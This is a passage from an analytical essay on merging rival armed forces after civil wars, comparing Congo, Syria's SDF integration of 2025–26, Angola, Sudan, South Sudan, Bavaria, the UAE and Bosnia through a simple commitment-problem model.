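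The M23 lost that war in 2013. It resumed fighting several years later and captured Goma and Bukavu, the capitals of the two Kivus, in early 2025. The 2009 bargain explains the group's origins and many of its leaders, but little of its later success, which came long after the bargain had failed.

### Why rebels resist individual entry

If the Congolese army had been able to scatter the CNDP's men in 2009, Ntaganda could hardly have organised a mutiny. A fighter serving among strangers at the other end of the country cannot easily respond to a former commander and has little to gain by trying. Individual integration is clearly the best of the three designs for securing obedience.

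But individual entry is also the hardest to agree on, for the same reason. A movement that accepts it gives up nearly all its strength at once, and in the worked example that kind of loss leads to war. Nkunda's soldiers chose rebellion over *brassage*. Bloc entry spares the movement that loss at first, and the government may accept it in the hope of breaking up the bloc later.

In theory, the government could do this safely in small steps, such as moving one battalion a year or replacing a few officers at a time. Kinshasa intended something like this. But an intact bloc can refuse each step, and one with a foreign sponsor can refuse for a long time. The CNDP's commanders also used the time to grow richer and recruit allies from other armed groups, so each year the small steps meant to weaken them began when they were stronger.

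This also makes it hard to judge the designs by their results. Governments can usually impose individual entry when they are winning, and they concede bloc entry when they are not. If individual entry had a better record, that would be partly because it tends to follow victories, which leave the losing side with little capacity to fight again. A fair comparison would need equally strong rebels who received different terms. Syria is unusual because the same force faced both designs within two weeks, though its strength had changed greatly just before that.

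### Syria's year of negotiation

The Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), a Kurdish-led army, had been the main American partner in Syria against the Islamic State group. In mid-2025 it had an estimated 100,000 fighters, according to the EUAA, the European Union's asylum agency. On 10 March 2025, three months after the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government, SDF commander Mazloum Abdi signed an agreement with the new president, Ahmad al-Sharaa. Under it, the state would take over the border crossings, the airport and the oil and gas fields in the north-east, and the region's civil and military institutions would be integrated, all by the end of the year.

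The two sides disagreed about what integrating a military institution meant. The SDF wanted to join the army as a bloc and keep its internal structure. *From agreement to dissolution* (Alalouni, 2026), a timeline from the state news agency SANA, gives the government's view. According to the timeline, the agreement had never allowed for an independent military entity, and the dispute at the end of 2025 was over the form of integration and the chain of command. The timeline blames neither side by name for the missed deadline, but the only violations it mentions are those the government accused the SDF of committing.

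The two sides were closer to agreement than these positions suggest. *The SDF's Approach to Integration Talks in Syria* (van Wilgenburg, 2026) reports that by December the government had agreed verbally to take in the SDF as three divisions with 50,000 fighters and two special battalions, one for counter-terrorism and one for women. The SDF had proposed 70 of its commanders for posts in these units, the defence ministry and the general staff. It wanted written guarantees and a decentralised state, but the government insisted on central rule.

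Turkey made an agreement harder to reach. It regards the SDF as an extension of the PKK, the Kurdish movement that has fought the Turkish state for decades. Turkish defence officials publicly demanded that the SDF disband and that its fighters join as individuals. Van Wilgenburg writes that in private, senior Turkish officials supported the March agreement and talked more about removing the PKK's non-Syrian fighters and returning heavy weapons factories to the government. Kurdish officials still saw Turkey as the main obstacle, a view that was also convenient because it shifted attention from their own refusals.

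The SDF could also point out that the government had already accepted bloc integration from its allies. Several factions that Turkey had supported during the civil war had become divisions of the new army, among them the 62nd, 76th and 86th. The SDF complained that these divisions still answered mainly to their own commanders. The head of the 86th, Abu Hatim Shaqra, was under American sanctions and had reportedly been involved in the murder of a Kurdish politician in 2019. Other divisions, such as the 60th and 72nd, had mixed several factions with new recruits, so not every division was a bloc. Still, the SDF had reason to think that the government objected to separate commands mainly when it didn't trust the commanders.

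A small experiment with joint units failed in the meantime. Under a deal of 1 April 2025, government security forces and the Asayish, the Kurdish internal security force, set up joint checkpoints around two Kurdish neighbourhoods of Aleppo. In December the two sides fought there and, as in Malakal, the joint force broke up. Each side accused the other of leaving the checkpoints first.

### The offensive of January 2026

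The deadline passed, and another meeting on 4 January brought no result. Fighting resumed in Aleppo on 6 January, and within five days the government controlled both neighbourhoods. It then moved against SDF positions further east. By 18 January the SDF had lost about 80 percent of the territory it had held at the start of the month.

Much of this collapse came from within SDF-held areas. In Deir ez-Zor and Raqqa, where most people are Arabs, tribal fighters rose against the SDF, including defectors from its own ranks such as the al-Sanadid militia of the Shammar tribe. The SDF had demanded to keep its own structure inside the Syrian army, but it itself contained forces with separate loyalties, which it lost in its first serious crisis. A 2025 estimate of 100,000 fighters was a poor guide to how many would obey Abdi in January.

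The terms for the SDF's fighters changed with the territory it held.

| Date | What the SDF held | Terms for its fighters |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Nearly all of Hasakah province, about half of Raqqa, and Deir ez-Zor east of the Euphrates | Three divisions with 50,000 fighters and two special battalions, promised verbally |
| 18 January 2026 | About a fifth of the territory it had held on 1 January | Individual entry into the defence and interior ministries |
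| 30 January 2026 | Kobane, and Kurdish areas around Hasakah, Qamishli and al-Malikiyah | Four brigades of SDF fighters |

Under the compromise of 30 January (SANA dates it to the 29th), the Hasakah, Qamishli and al-Malikiyah brigades would form a new division in the north-east. A fourth brigade, from Kobane, would join an existing division in Aleppo. Both sides would pull their soldiers back from the front lines in Hasakah province, and internal security units would replace them. The Asayish would join the state's security forces as small local units. The government refused to admit the SDF's Women's Protection Units to the army, saying the army had no female component, but offered their members police work.

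### What delay cost the SDF

In December the SDF could have had three divisions, but by the end of January it had to settle for four brigades, one of them under a division in another province. The simplest explanation is that it waited while its position worsened.

The SDF lost its outside protection first. The United States had begun to support the new government, which joined the international coalition against the Islamic State in November 2025. American forces did not intervene on the SDF's side during the January offensive. An unwritten promise of protection ended when American interests changed, as one would expect from Walter's work on guarantees. According to Jusoor's *U.S. Withdrawal Shifts Damascus-SDF Calculus*, the last American troops left Syria in April 2026.

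The deadline also became a liability for the SDF. While the March agreement was in force, the government could not attack without breaking it. The government used the year to organise its army and win over the leaders of Arab tribes, then opened its offensive soon after the agreement ran out. Fighters from those tribes did much of the damage to the SDF.

Middle East Institute's *Integration or conflict in northeastern Syria* reports that the government suspected Abdi of stalling, either because he could not persuade more radical Kurds to accept his compromises or because the SDF did not want to give up the near-independence it had enjoyed since 2012. The SDF also had a more sympathetic reason to wait. More than 1,400 people had died in violence on the Syrian coast in March 2025, and over 1,100 in Suwayda, a mainly Druze province, in July. A minority that had seen this happen under the new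 government would want more than a verbal promise before handing over its weapons. The two explanations are compatible, since a commander can fear for his people and also want to keep ruling a quarter of the country.

It is less certain that accepting the December offer would have left the SDF better off in the long run. The offer was verbal, and nobody could have enforced it. The government could have admitted three divisions and then gradually weakened their commanders, as Kinshasa had planned to do with the CNDP. The Arab fighters who defected in January might still have defected after joining those divisions. But by waiting, the SDF clearly lost the chance to bargain with territory it still held, as well as the lives of some of its soldiers and civilians.

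The SDF secured better terms between 18 and 30 January, although a side that has just lost four-fifths of its territory does not normally do so. The government had already taken most of the Arab areas. The remaining territory was mainly Kurdish, so the government had fewer tribal allies to help it advance, and the SDF still had an estimated 50,000 to 80,000 fighters. American diplomats and officers were also pressing for a settlement that would bring the SDF's Kurdish core into the state. Conquering the last fifth would probably have been much harder for the government than conquering the first four-fifths, and accepting four brigades was a small concession by comparison.

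### Who commands the four brigades

The agreement of 30 January is a form of bloc integration, although a smaller and more dispersed one than the SDF had wanted. It settled the number of brigades and where they would belong, but not who would run them. In April the two sides were still arguing about command structures, officers' ranks and the future of the Asayish. The EUAA reports that the government was pressing for central control while the SDF tried to keep part of its own command. In early May the authorities announced that the four brigades had officially joined the army.

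The Kurdish side declared both civil and military integration complete on 20 August (Margolin and Tabler, *After the SDF*, 2026). In a speech on 25 August, Abdi announced the SDF's "dissolution as an independent military force" (Reuters, *Syria's Kurdish-led SDF dissolves as part of integration with Damascus*, 2026). Sources told Oweis that prolonged American pressure had made it futile for the force to continue (*How pressure and months of stalling finally brought about the SDF's dissolution*, 2026).

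Integration continued after these announcements. Al Abdo (2026), in *Kurds weigh hope and caution as Syria’s SDF dissolves*, an Associated Press report from the day after the speech, found the transition smoother than many had expected but wrote that the fighters were still being integrated. Hürriyet Daily News' *Syrian gov’t sends more forces to Hasakah after SDF dissolution* described the dissolution as taking effect once integration was complete. On 1 September more than 100 government security personnel drove into the centre of Hasakah, while a delegation worked on moving former SDF security men into the military police. Four days later a Syrian official told Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) that integration was "moving toward completion".

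These reports establish that the SDF has given up its name and its claim to be a separate army, but not who controls the brigades. Most of the evidence consists of announcements by the two parties, who both benefit from describing the merger as a success. Doing so lets the government claim to have unified the country and protects the places that former SDF leaders have won in the new army. It is encouraging that there has been no large-scale fighting since January, but the CNDP's merger also had no open mutiny in its first three years.

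Congo's experience suggests that whether officers accept transfers would be better evidence of integration. The first clear sign of trouble there came in September 2010, when former CNDP officers refused transfers, a year and a half before the mutiny. In Syria, the corresponding test would be whether the defence ministry can replace the Hasakah Brigade's commander with an outsider or send the brigade to another part of the country. An order to confront Kurdish protesters would be a harsher test. Unlike the M23, Kurdish mutineers would be unlikely to get help from a neighbouring state, and Turkey would more probably help to crush them.

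On 1 October commanders of the Hasakah Brigade told Hawar, a Kurdish news agency, that they were ready to defend Syria and to protect "their areas", which a loyal local garrison might also say. Hawar reported the same day that Abdi, the SDF's former commander, would lead meetings at the interior ministry to complete the integration. He was therefore still negotiating for the SDF's members five weeks after he dissolved it.

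## Wars that began when the merger fell due

Two rival armies can share a state for years as long as neither has to dissolve. Each side gets its share of offices and revenue, and can still fight later if the other cheats. An election, an order to move troops or a deadline for the merger can end this calm within weeks, because a side must then either give up its army or openly break the agreement, which gives its partner a reason to attack.

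In the earlier worked example of the commitment problem, whether a side fights now depends heavily on whether it believes the merger will happen on time. Suppose it receives half the prize each year and has a 0.5 chance of winning a war, so fighting now is worth 4.0. If it expects the merger to slip by a year, it can take its half share and still fight next year at full strength, which is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 4.0 = 4.1. If it expects the merger to go ahead and cut its chance of winning to 0.2, waiting is worth only 0.5 + 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.94. Waiting is therefore better only if the side puts the chance of a postponement at about 95 percent or more, though this threshold would be lower with a less greedy partner. A merger date is fairly harmless when everyone expects it to slip, but outside pressure to keep it can make it dangerous.

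An election can force the same choice even if no units are dissolved, because the winner will command the merged army. Yemen's 1993 election, for example, made the southern leaders more dependent on their own army.

### Southern Sudan, 1972 to 1983

Sudan's first civil war ended in 1972, when President Gaafar Nimeiri's government and the southern rebels signed an agreement in Addis Ababa. The south received its own regional government and half of the army command there. Many former rebels joined the national army but went on serving together in the south. The two forces were still only partly integrated when the peace ended eleven years later.

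In 1983 Nimeiri tried to transfer southern troops to the north. Soldiers at Bor refused to go, and in May the army attacked them. The mutineers escaped towards Ethiopia and became the core of the SPLA, which fought Khartoum until 2005. Krebs and Licklider stress that the war returned when Nimeiri tried to deepen integration and strengthen the central state, not because the parties had refused to integrate their armies.

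The order would have immediately and greatly weakened the south. Southern battalions could resist the government while stationed among their own people but not from northern garrisons, and moving them would have left northern troops in control of the region.

Nimeiri was also dismantling the rest of the 1972 bargain. In June 1983 he split the southern region into three, which abolished its government, and in September he imposed Islamic law on the whole country. Many southerners would have turned against him even without the garrison transfers. The transfers probably explain when the revolt began and why it had trained soldiers from the start better than they explain why so many southerners supported it.

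### Angola's election of 1992

The Bicesse Accords of May 1991 ended sixteen years of war between Angola's government, under President José Eduardo dos Santos of the MPLA party, and UNITA, the rebel movement led by Jonas Savimbi. Both sides' troops were to gather in camps. Some would then join a new army of 50,000, and the rest would go home. The accords required the new army to be complete by the general election, according to the *Detailed Timeline* in the Peace Accords Matrix, a University of Notre Dame database on how parties carry out peace agreements. The two sides set the vote for 29 and 30 September 1992.

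The table gives the counts in Peace Accords Matrix's *Demobilization* entry for Angola, most of which come from UN reports.

| Date | Measure | Government | UNITA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 October 1991 | In camps | 68,666 of 115,640 (59%) | 26,968 of 49,800 (54%) |
| 1 August 1992 | In camps | 37% | 85% |
| 2 September 1992 | Demobilised | 54,737 (45%) | 7,257 (24%) |
| 7 October 1992 | Demobilised | 96,620 (about 80%) | A "much lower proportion" |

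For most of this period, UNITA's soldiers stayed in the camps with their units and officers, who could call them back to war in a day. Because they stayed, UNITA looked like the more obedient side. The government's army, meanwhile, was disintegrating. Maier (1992), in *Semblance of unity for Angola's election*, described soldiers marching through Huambo, firing their rifles in the air and demanding their discharge papers.

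The new army hardly existed. Less than three weeks before the vote, The Independent reported that 1,500 retrained soldiers had been sworn in and another 8,000 were ready. The total of 9,500 is 19 percent of 50,000, the same share the UN reported for 2 September, so the UN's figure probably included trained men who had not yet been sworn in. On the eve of the election, Maier put the number trained at 8,800 and wrote that some 40,000 of the original 150,000 troops had yet to demobilise. A Western officer in the training programme told him that neither side had ever seemed "really serious about it".

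Both sides had prepared alternatives to the merged army. The government had put much of its effort into a new anti-riot police force of about 20,000, and Savimbi had begun to form a "personal safety corps". On 27 September they still declared both old armies "formally extinct" and put generals from each side in charge of the new one. The new army had fewer than 10,000 trained men, so the declaration changed little apart from the legal position.

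The military balance also appears to have moved towards UNITA just before it lost the election. Going by the UN's percentages, the government had about 67,000 men still to demobilise on 2 September and UNITA had about 23,000. By 7 October the government had only about 24,000 left. If UNITA had released few more men in the meantime, the two sides were then roughly equal, although the government had begun the year with a large advantage. These are rough estimates that leave out the police. They also assume a UNITA force of about 30,000, the size implied by the UN's percentage, although 49,800 had been counted a year earlier. A larger UNITA force would make the shift greater.

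Savimbi lost to dos Santos in the first round and called the vote fraudulent. According to Peace Accords Matrix's *Military Reform*, UNITA withdrew from the new army on 5 October, eight days after the two sides had founded it. The UN Security Council expressed concern that UNITA's generals were leaving it. On 17 October the UN envoy certified the election despite its deficiencies. Dos Santos had fallen just short of a majority, but the run-off never took place, and by the end of the month the two sides were fighting in the capital, Luanda.

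Savimbi might have rejected defeat however far the merger had gone, but Bicesse made it easy for him because only one man could win the presidency and the loser still had most of an army. The agreement also gave him a reason to act quickly, since the government could rebuild its forces once it had a recognised mandate, and UNITA's men would not stay in their camps indefinitely.

### Sudan's argument over two years or ten

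In 2023 war broke out in Sudan over the merger of two state forces, the regular army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF). The RSF was founded in 2013, largely from Arab militias in Darfur, in the west of the country. President Omar al-Bashir used it as a counterweight to the army. The two forces removed him in 2019, and in October 2021 they overthrew the civilians with whom they had shared power. The army's commander, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, led the ruling council, and the RSF's commander, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, was his deputy.

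The coup left Burhan and Hemedti without a functioning government and with a failing economy. On 5 December 2022 they signed a framework agreement with civilian parties, which promised a civilian government and a single professional army that would absorb the RSF. According to Crisis Group's *Stopping Sudan's Descent into Full-Blown Civil War* (2023), the agreement left the timetable for absorbing the RSF open and placed the force under a civilian head of state, rather than Burhan, during the transition. Hemedti therefore championed the agreement, while Burhan signed under heavy foreign pressure.

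The army wanted the merger finished in two years and the RSF wanted ten, according to ACLED's *Sudan Situation Update* (2023) and several other accounts. But Burhan had briefly accepted the longer period. Volker Perthes, who then headed the UN mission in Sudan, writes in SWP's *Sudan's Transition to War* (2024) that Burhan and Hemedti signed a paper before the final talks that allowed "up to ten years". Burhan had apparently not consulted his fellow commanders, and some were plainly unhappy about it.

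A gradual loss of strength is safer than a sudden one, so the length of the timetable could determine whether war broke out. In the model, if the RSF's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.2 over two years, it drops by 0.15 a year, enough to make the RSF fight an opponent that bargains hard. Over ten years it drops by only 0.03 a year, which the RSF could accept.

By the same reasoning, the army should have been able to accept a ten-year timeline unless it expected the RSF to keep growing. It had reason to expect this, as both forces were recruiting hard in Darfur and the Pakistani newspaper Dawn cited estimates of up to 100,000 RSF fighters. Crisis Group reports that the army was unwilling to give the RSF a decade to extend its influence and entrench its autonomy.

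Assal (2023), in *War in Sudan 15 April 2023*, considers the chain of command a more serious dispute than the timetable. The army wanted the RSF to report to Burhan, and the RSF insisted on reporting to the civilian head of state. This seems right, because who commanded the RSF determined how much a long timetable would matter. Over ten years, Burhan could have gradually replaced the RSF's officers if it reported to him, whereas reporting to a civilian head of state would have kept it outside Burhan's reach until well after the next election. Rift Valley Institute's *Hemedti Challenges SAF's Control over Sudan* (2023) concludes that the RSF wanted this second outcome, and that neither force was likely to accept a reform that really reduced its size or put it under effective civilian control.

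### From the last talks to 15 April 2023

The negotiators had deferred five difficult subjects to a series of workshops and took up the army last, so they had little time for it before the deadline.

- On 11 March, after a military build-up in Khartoum, Burhan and Hemedti agreed that the RSF would withdraw troops from the capital area and that a joint committee would oversee security.
- At the end of March the army's delegates walked out of the workshop on military reform before its closing session. A military source told Sudan Tribune's *RSF declare firm commitment to the formation of single army in Sudan* (2023) that they rejected the ten-year period.
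- On 6 April Burhan admitted in public that the dispute over the RSF had delayed the signing of the final agreement.
- On 11 April the deadline for naming a civilian government passed, after the parties had twice failed to sign, as Africanews' *Sudan fails to meet deadline to form civilian govt* (2023) reported.
- On 13 April, by Crisis Group's dating, the RSF moved a large force close to the air base at Merowe, north of Khartoum. The army told it to stand down. Perthes puts the move two days earlier.

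On 14 April, Hemedti's brother and deputy assured UN, African Union and regional envoys that there would "never be war" between the two forces. Their technical committee was due to meet again the next morning, but at about eight o'clock that morning fighting began in Khartoum, at an RSF camp and at Burhan's residence.

Nobody has established which side fired first. Perthes describes three accounts that he finds plausible. In the first, officers loyal to al-Bashir's Islamist movement attacked the RSF without the army leadership's knowledge, to wreck the transition. In the second, which is the army's, the RSF tried to kill Burhan, which would have made Hemedti head of state. In the third, each side planned to kill the other's leaders. The army had more than 400 officers seconded to the RSF, and without Hemedti and his brother, those officers might have taken command of the force or made it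 collapse. Perthes notes that the RSF was much better prepared for fighting in the city, which gives some support to the account of an attempted coup, but he also thinks the shooting could have started by accident.

The secondment shows one way a partial merger can frighten the smaller force. The army might have used the officers to seize the RSF from inside, so Hemedti had to fear suddenly losing command even without a full merger.

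### How much the merger dispute explains

The two forces had many reasons to fight besides the timetable. Each owned banks and trading companies, and Hemedti's family had gold mines. Their leaders risked prosecution for past atrocities if civilians took over. The Rift Valley Institute traces the war to the long dominance of Sudan's centre over its outlying regions, which the RSF's rise from Darfur threatened to reverse. Perthes thinks the generals mainly fell out over the spoils of their coup. Al Jazeera Centre for Studies' *The Conflict between the Sudanese Army and the RSF* blames the army's refusal to accept a parallel army that threatened its monopoly on force, and plays down personal rivalry.

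Most of these conflicts of interest were years old, but the army and the RSF had still seized power together twice, and they had avoided war while nobody required them to merge. The framework agreement required them to settle who would command whom, by a deadline that foreign governments and Sudanese civilians were pressing them to meet. The merger therefore best explains why the war began when it did. Crisis Group's *A Race against Time to Halt Sudan's Collapse* (2023), written two months into the war, also calls the dispute over the security forces its trigger.

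Besides the talks, Burhan's proposal for a new military council also raised tension in those months, because it might have cost Hemedti his post as deputy. Opponents of civilian rule had their own reasons to use the merger dispute to bring down the agreement. A later merger date might have calmed Hemedti without satisfying them.

Crisis Group suggested that mediators offer the army a faster merger in return for a broader command that included Hemedti. This addresses the real difficulty better than a compromise deadline of five or six years would, because it gives the weaker side some control over the army it is joining. Hemedti would still have needed a reason to believe that Burhan would not dismiss him once the RSF had dissolved.

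### South Sudan's unified forces

South Sudan, independent since 2011, has tried to avoid this kind of confrontation mainly by postponing it. Its army split in December 2013, when war broke out between forces loyal to President Salva Kiir and followers of his former vice-president, Riek Machar. A peace agreement in August 2015 allowed Machar to return to the capital, Juba, with his own troops. A UN plane brought in the first opposition platoon in spring 2016.

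On 8 July 2016, while Kiir and Machar were meeting in the presidential palace in Juba, their bodyguards began shooting at each other outside. Both forces were frightened and, being in the same city, had little time to find out whether a shot was an accident. They fought in the city for several days. Machar's troops were heavily outnumbered, and he fled with them. No merger deadline fell that week, so the fighting resembles the battle between the two brigades at Amran more than the wars in Angola or Khartoum.

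A new agreement in 2018 promised to train soldiers from all sides together as unified forces, to be ready before Kiir and Machar formed a government. The leaders postponed the government twice in 2019, then formed it in February 2020 without the unified forces. The parties still had not finished unifying their forces in August 2026, according to *South Sudan Political Parties Commit to Peaceful Political Competition* (Addamah, 2026).

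The elections that were to end the transition were also postponed. The parties missed a date in 2022 and set another for December 2024. New Vision's *South Sudan sets December date for first post-independence elections* (2026) reports that political leaders postponed that vote by extending the transition for two years. The next date was 22 December 2026. The political scientist Jan Pospisil wrote in allAfrica's *South Sudan Wants to Hold Elections in December* (2026) that the vote was meant to replace the power-sharing government with an elected one. Machar's party would therefore have lost its guaranteed posts while the armies were still separate, much as the southern leaders did in Yemen.

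By then the power-sharing had broken down. Fighting between government and opposition forces escalated in early 2025, and in March the government put Machar under house arrest. He and seven others are on trial for treason, murder and crimes against humanity over an attack on an army garrison at Nasir, in the north-east. They deny the charges. In September 2026 a caretaker administration replaced the unity government. On 14 November, the day voter registration was due to begin, the election commission postponed the vote again, to 11 February 2027, without giving a reason, according to ABC News' *South Sudan postpones first national elections again, to February 2027* (2026).

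South Sudan therefore entered December 2026 without unified forces or a government that included both sides. Radio France Internationale's *South Sudan Postpones First National Elections Until February* (2026) described escalating, deadly clashes between Kiir's troops and Machar's followers in the preceding months. An attack in Western Equatoria killed two ruling-party delegates two days before the postponement.

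### Whether postponement bought peace

The extensions helped keep the two main parties from returning to all-out war for more than six years, from the 2018 agreement to the escalation of early 2025, though there was a great deal of local violence. Holding the vote in 2022 or 2024 would have forced Machar's side to choose between using its army and accepting probable defeat at the polls, as in Angola.

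The timing of the escalation is also evidence that deadlines do not explain everything. It came only months after the parties agreed to the two-year extension, when the next election was nearly two years away. If an approaching deadline were the main danger, this should have been one of the safer periods.

In the model, postponement keeps the peace only while each side receives enough in the meantime, which in the example means at least 40 percent of the prize. A party whose leader is in detention and whose ministers have lost their posts gets far less than that. Machar's arrest came after the first clashes of 2025, so it cannot have caused them, but it helps explain why another two-month delay would do little to calm his followers.

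Other missed deadlines, including those for Sudan's Joint Integrated Units after 2005, did not lead immediately to war. Wars attract more study than missed deadlines that pass peacefully, so a list of wars that began at deadlines overstates the danger of deadlines. The dangerous cases were mostly dates or orders that one party, or its foreign backers, tried to enforce before the other party was ready. Nimeiri sent troops against soldiers who refused to move, and Angola voted on schedule with only a fifth of its new army trained. In Syria, the government attacked soon after the SDF missed the agreed date for integration.

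Mozambique, by contrast, delayed its election until most of the soldiers had gone home. Angola's election had just failed, and the UN envoy to Mozambique, Aldo Ajello, made the vote depend on demobilisation. "We would not vote with arms," he said, as quoted in Peace Accords Matrix's *Demobilization* entry for Mozambique. The election took place in October 1994, a year later than the peace agreement had planned. The delay gave both parties a reason to demobilise, because there would be no election otherwise. UN troops and money also supported the process, and the rebel movement wanted to compete for votes.

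South Sudan's leaders mostly extended their own terms in office each time they extended the transition, so they lost little by leaving the forces separate. In September 2026, analysts at the Institute for Security Studies, a South African research organisation, argued in allAfrica's *Credible Elections Are No Longer Possible in South Sudan* (2026) that attention should turn from the vote to saving the 2018 peace deal. A delay could still be worthwhile if it were used to save the deal. But the new timetable allowed less than three months, and it did not require unified forces or an agreement with Machar before the February vote.

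## Unions and settlements that lasted with separate forces

Separate armies within one state don't always go to war with each other. Bavaria had its own army inside the German Empire from 1871 to 1918, and Dubai had its own force inside the United Arab Emirates until 1997. Bosnia's three wartime armies remained for ten years after the 1995 peace and never went back to war. In Mozambique, RENAMO kept armed men for a quarter of a century after its settlement, and when fighting resumed it stayed small. Four cases are too few to show how often separate armies are safe.

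### Bavaria in the German Empire

Bavaria and Prussia had been at war only five years before they joined the same empire. Bavaria sided with Austria in 1866, lost, and made peace that August. It paid Prussia 30 million guilders and ceded a few territories in Franconia. *Defensive alliance between Prussia and Bavaria*, on the cultural portal bavarikon, describes the accompanying alliance as a much more serious concession. Each state promised to support the other in war, and Bavaria agreed to place its troops under the Prussian king's supreme command if war came.

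On 23 November 1870, while Bavaria and Prussia were fighting France, Bavaria signed a treaty at Versailles to join the Prussian-led federation that became the German Empire. bavarikon's *Bavaria's Privileges* says that in return Bavaria kept military sovereignty in peacetime, its own railways, post and telegraph, and the revenue from taxes on beer and spirits. The military articles of the federal constitution did not apply to Bavaria. Its king commanded its army in peacetime, and the emperor, who was also king of Prussia, took command when a war began.

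The treaty settled who would lead Bavarian soldiers against France, but it did little to prevent a quarrel between Munich and Berlin, because in that case the soldiers would still have answered to their own king. Prussia's size probably did more to prevent one, since Prussia had about three-fifths of the empire's population and Bavaria about an eighth. In the earlier model, a side with a 10 percent chance of winning a war will accept any lasting share of the prize above 8 percent, and Bavaria's privileges could plausibly have been worth that much. Prussia also gave up little by tolerating an army that could not defeat it and would serve under its command abroad. Nobody had set a date for dissolving the Bavarian army, so Bavaria had no approaching loss to fight over.

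Many Bavarians nevertheless disliked the bargain. The lower chamber ratified it only on 21 January 1871, by 102 votes to 48, after the other southern states had done so (dates from Archontology's *Germany*). Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian minister who negotiated the union, tried to avoid offending Bavarian pride. In a letter of November 1870, published as *Negotiating Kaiserdom*, he suggested that King Ludwig II take the lead in proposing Prussia's king as emperor. Bavaria's troops fought under German command in the First World War, and the separate army disappeared soon after defeat and revolution had brought down both monarchies.

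### The Emirates and Dubai's late entry

The United Arab Emirates was formed in December 1971, as Britain withdrew from the Gulf. Iran had just occupied three nearby islands, Abu Musa and the two Tunbs. By the mid-1970s the new federation had several military and police forces, including one each in Abu Dhabi, Dubai, Sharjah and Ras al-Khaimah, according to The National's *From desert beginnings to missile defence*.

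On 6 May 1976 the Federal Supreme Council of the United Arab Emirates, made up of the emirates' rulers, decided to merge all the country's armed forces under one command. That November the rulers amended the constitution to let the federal government raise armed forces and buy weapons. Dubai's troops formally joined the new structure but continued to take orders from Dubai.

The arrangement nearly broke down in 1978, when the federation's president, Sheikh Zayed of Abu Dhabi, appointed one of his sons commander-in-chief and Dubai's ruler, Sheikh Rashid, refused to accept it. In 1979 supporters of a stronger federation demanded that the emirates fully merge their armies and pool their revenues, but Dubai and Ras al-Khaimah resisted. Kuwait mediated, and Rashid became federal prime minister while Dubai kept its force. Unlike Nimeiri in southern Sudan, Zayed did not send troops to enforce the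 merger.

Dubai gave up its separate force on 2 December 1997, the federation's twenty-sixth anniversary. According to Gulf News' *UAE armed forces through the years*, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, who was both Dubai's crown prince and the federal defence minister, ordered the amalgamation to be completed. Dubai's ruling family therefore already held a senior post over the army that absorbed its own. Crisis Group proposed a similar arrangement for Sudan, where a place in the joint command might have made a merger less frightening to Hemedti.

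Military Periscope's *United Arab Emirates*, an undated reference entry, still lists an independent Dubai force of about 15,000. The figure probably dates from before 1997, since other accounts report that Dubai dissolved its forces that year.

Dubai's separate army lasted 26 years, although one Emirati sheikh, Faisal, told The National that separate armies "wouldn't have lasted". The rulers had good reasons not to fight during that time. Abu Dhabi had by far the most oil and paid for most of the federal budget, so the smaller emirates would have lost money by leaving. Each ruler also governed his own emirate by inheritance, and no federal decision about the army could easily end his rule.

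### Bosnia's armies after 1995

Bosnia had neither a shared enemy nor a generous senior partner. The Dayton agreement of December 1995 ended its war by dividing the country into two largely self-governing entities: a Federation of Bosniaks (Bosnian Muslims) and Croats, and the Serb-run Republika Srpska. Each kept its own army. Richard Holbrooke, the agreement's chief architect, later called this its most serious flaw, but he thought a single army was impossible because NATO had refused to disarm the parties. Short's *The Orao Affair* describes how Bosnia got one anyway.

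Bosnia had three armies in practice. The Federation's army consisted of three Bosniak corps and one Croat corps. Bosniaks and Croats served together only at headquarters and had separate supply systems and bank accounts. The Croat part drew all its money from abroad in the late 1990s, 83 percent of it from Croatia, while Belgrade paid the Bosnian Serb officers' wages until 2002. A national committee on military matters did not meet until 1998, and all sides boycotted it at times.

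Dayton at least kept the armies apart. Neither entity's troops could enter the other's territory without the consent of that entity's government and the national presidency. A NATO-led force, initially about 60,000 strong, enforced the ceasefire, supervised the boundaries, controlled the airspace and could search military sites. Walter thinks a settlement needs this kind of outside guarantee, and Bosnia's was far larger than most countries receive.

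The foreign troops may have prevented a war that the model would otherwise predict. From 1996 the United States trained and equipped the Federation's army, which by 1998 had a budget of over 400 million marks, compared with 70 million for the Serb army. The Serbs could see the military balance shifting against them but did not attack. They may also have been too weak to attack, since their army was close to defeat when the war ended.

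The Federation's own army nearly split in 2001. After losing ground in an election, the main Croat party tried to set up self-rule and asked Croat soldiers to refuse orders from non-Croats. Many took the Federation insignia off their uniforms, and the organisers paid officers to leave their posts. The attempt failed after international investigators examined the bank that financed it and Croatia's foreign ministry backed Bosnia's institutions. Congo's mutineers, by contrast, survived in 2012 because Rwanda helped them.

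### How Bosnia got a single army

In 2002 the United States discovered that Orao, an aviation company in Republika Srpska, had been servicing engines for Iraq's air force in breach of a UN embargo. Paddy Ashdown, a British politician, was then High Representative, the international official overseeing the peace agreement, with the power to dismiss Bosnian politicians and impose laws. He used the scandal to start reforming the armies. NATO had made national control of the armies a condition for joining its partnership programme, but had not asked for a single army. Ashdown told Short he had decided that he was a better judge of what was possible in Bosnia than officials in Brussels.

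In 2003 Bosnia's politicians accepted a national defence ministry and a single operational chain of command. They also agreed to cut the active forces by 40 percent, to 12,000, but the entities' own ministries still recruited, trained and equipped the soldiers (NATO 2004). The Defence Reform Commission (2005), which designed the reforms, found that the entities therefore still controlled the forces day to day. It recommended abolishing the entities' armies, and a single army began work on 1 January 2006.

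Raffi Gregorian, who co-chaired the commission, told Short that the Serb leaders themselves wanted the second reform to go far enough to satisfy NATO, because each round of changes hurt them so much politically. A party that fears attack should prefer to disarm in small steps, but with foreign troops in the country, the Serb leaders apparently worried more about how many damaging votes they faced than about how much they lost in each.

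Short argues that the scandal was the key to the merger, though some of Short's evidence comes from Ashdown and Gregorian, who had an interest in crediting their own work. The scandal did remove several Serb leaders who had stood in the way. Both armies were also running out of money. According to an audit of the 2000 budgets, by 2002 the Federation would be able to pay only one in three of its soldiers, and the Serb army two in three.

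Bosnia's new army still has a Bosniak, a Croat and a Serb infantry regiment. Each of its three brigades takes one battalion from each regiment, so the groups are mixed at brigade level but not within battalions. Krebs and Licklider describe the army as small and politically irrelevant, which may be part of why the country's leaders tolerate it.

### Bosnia in 2025 and 2026

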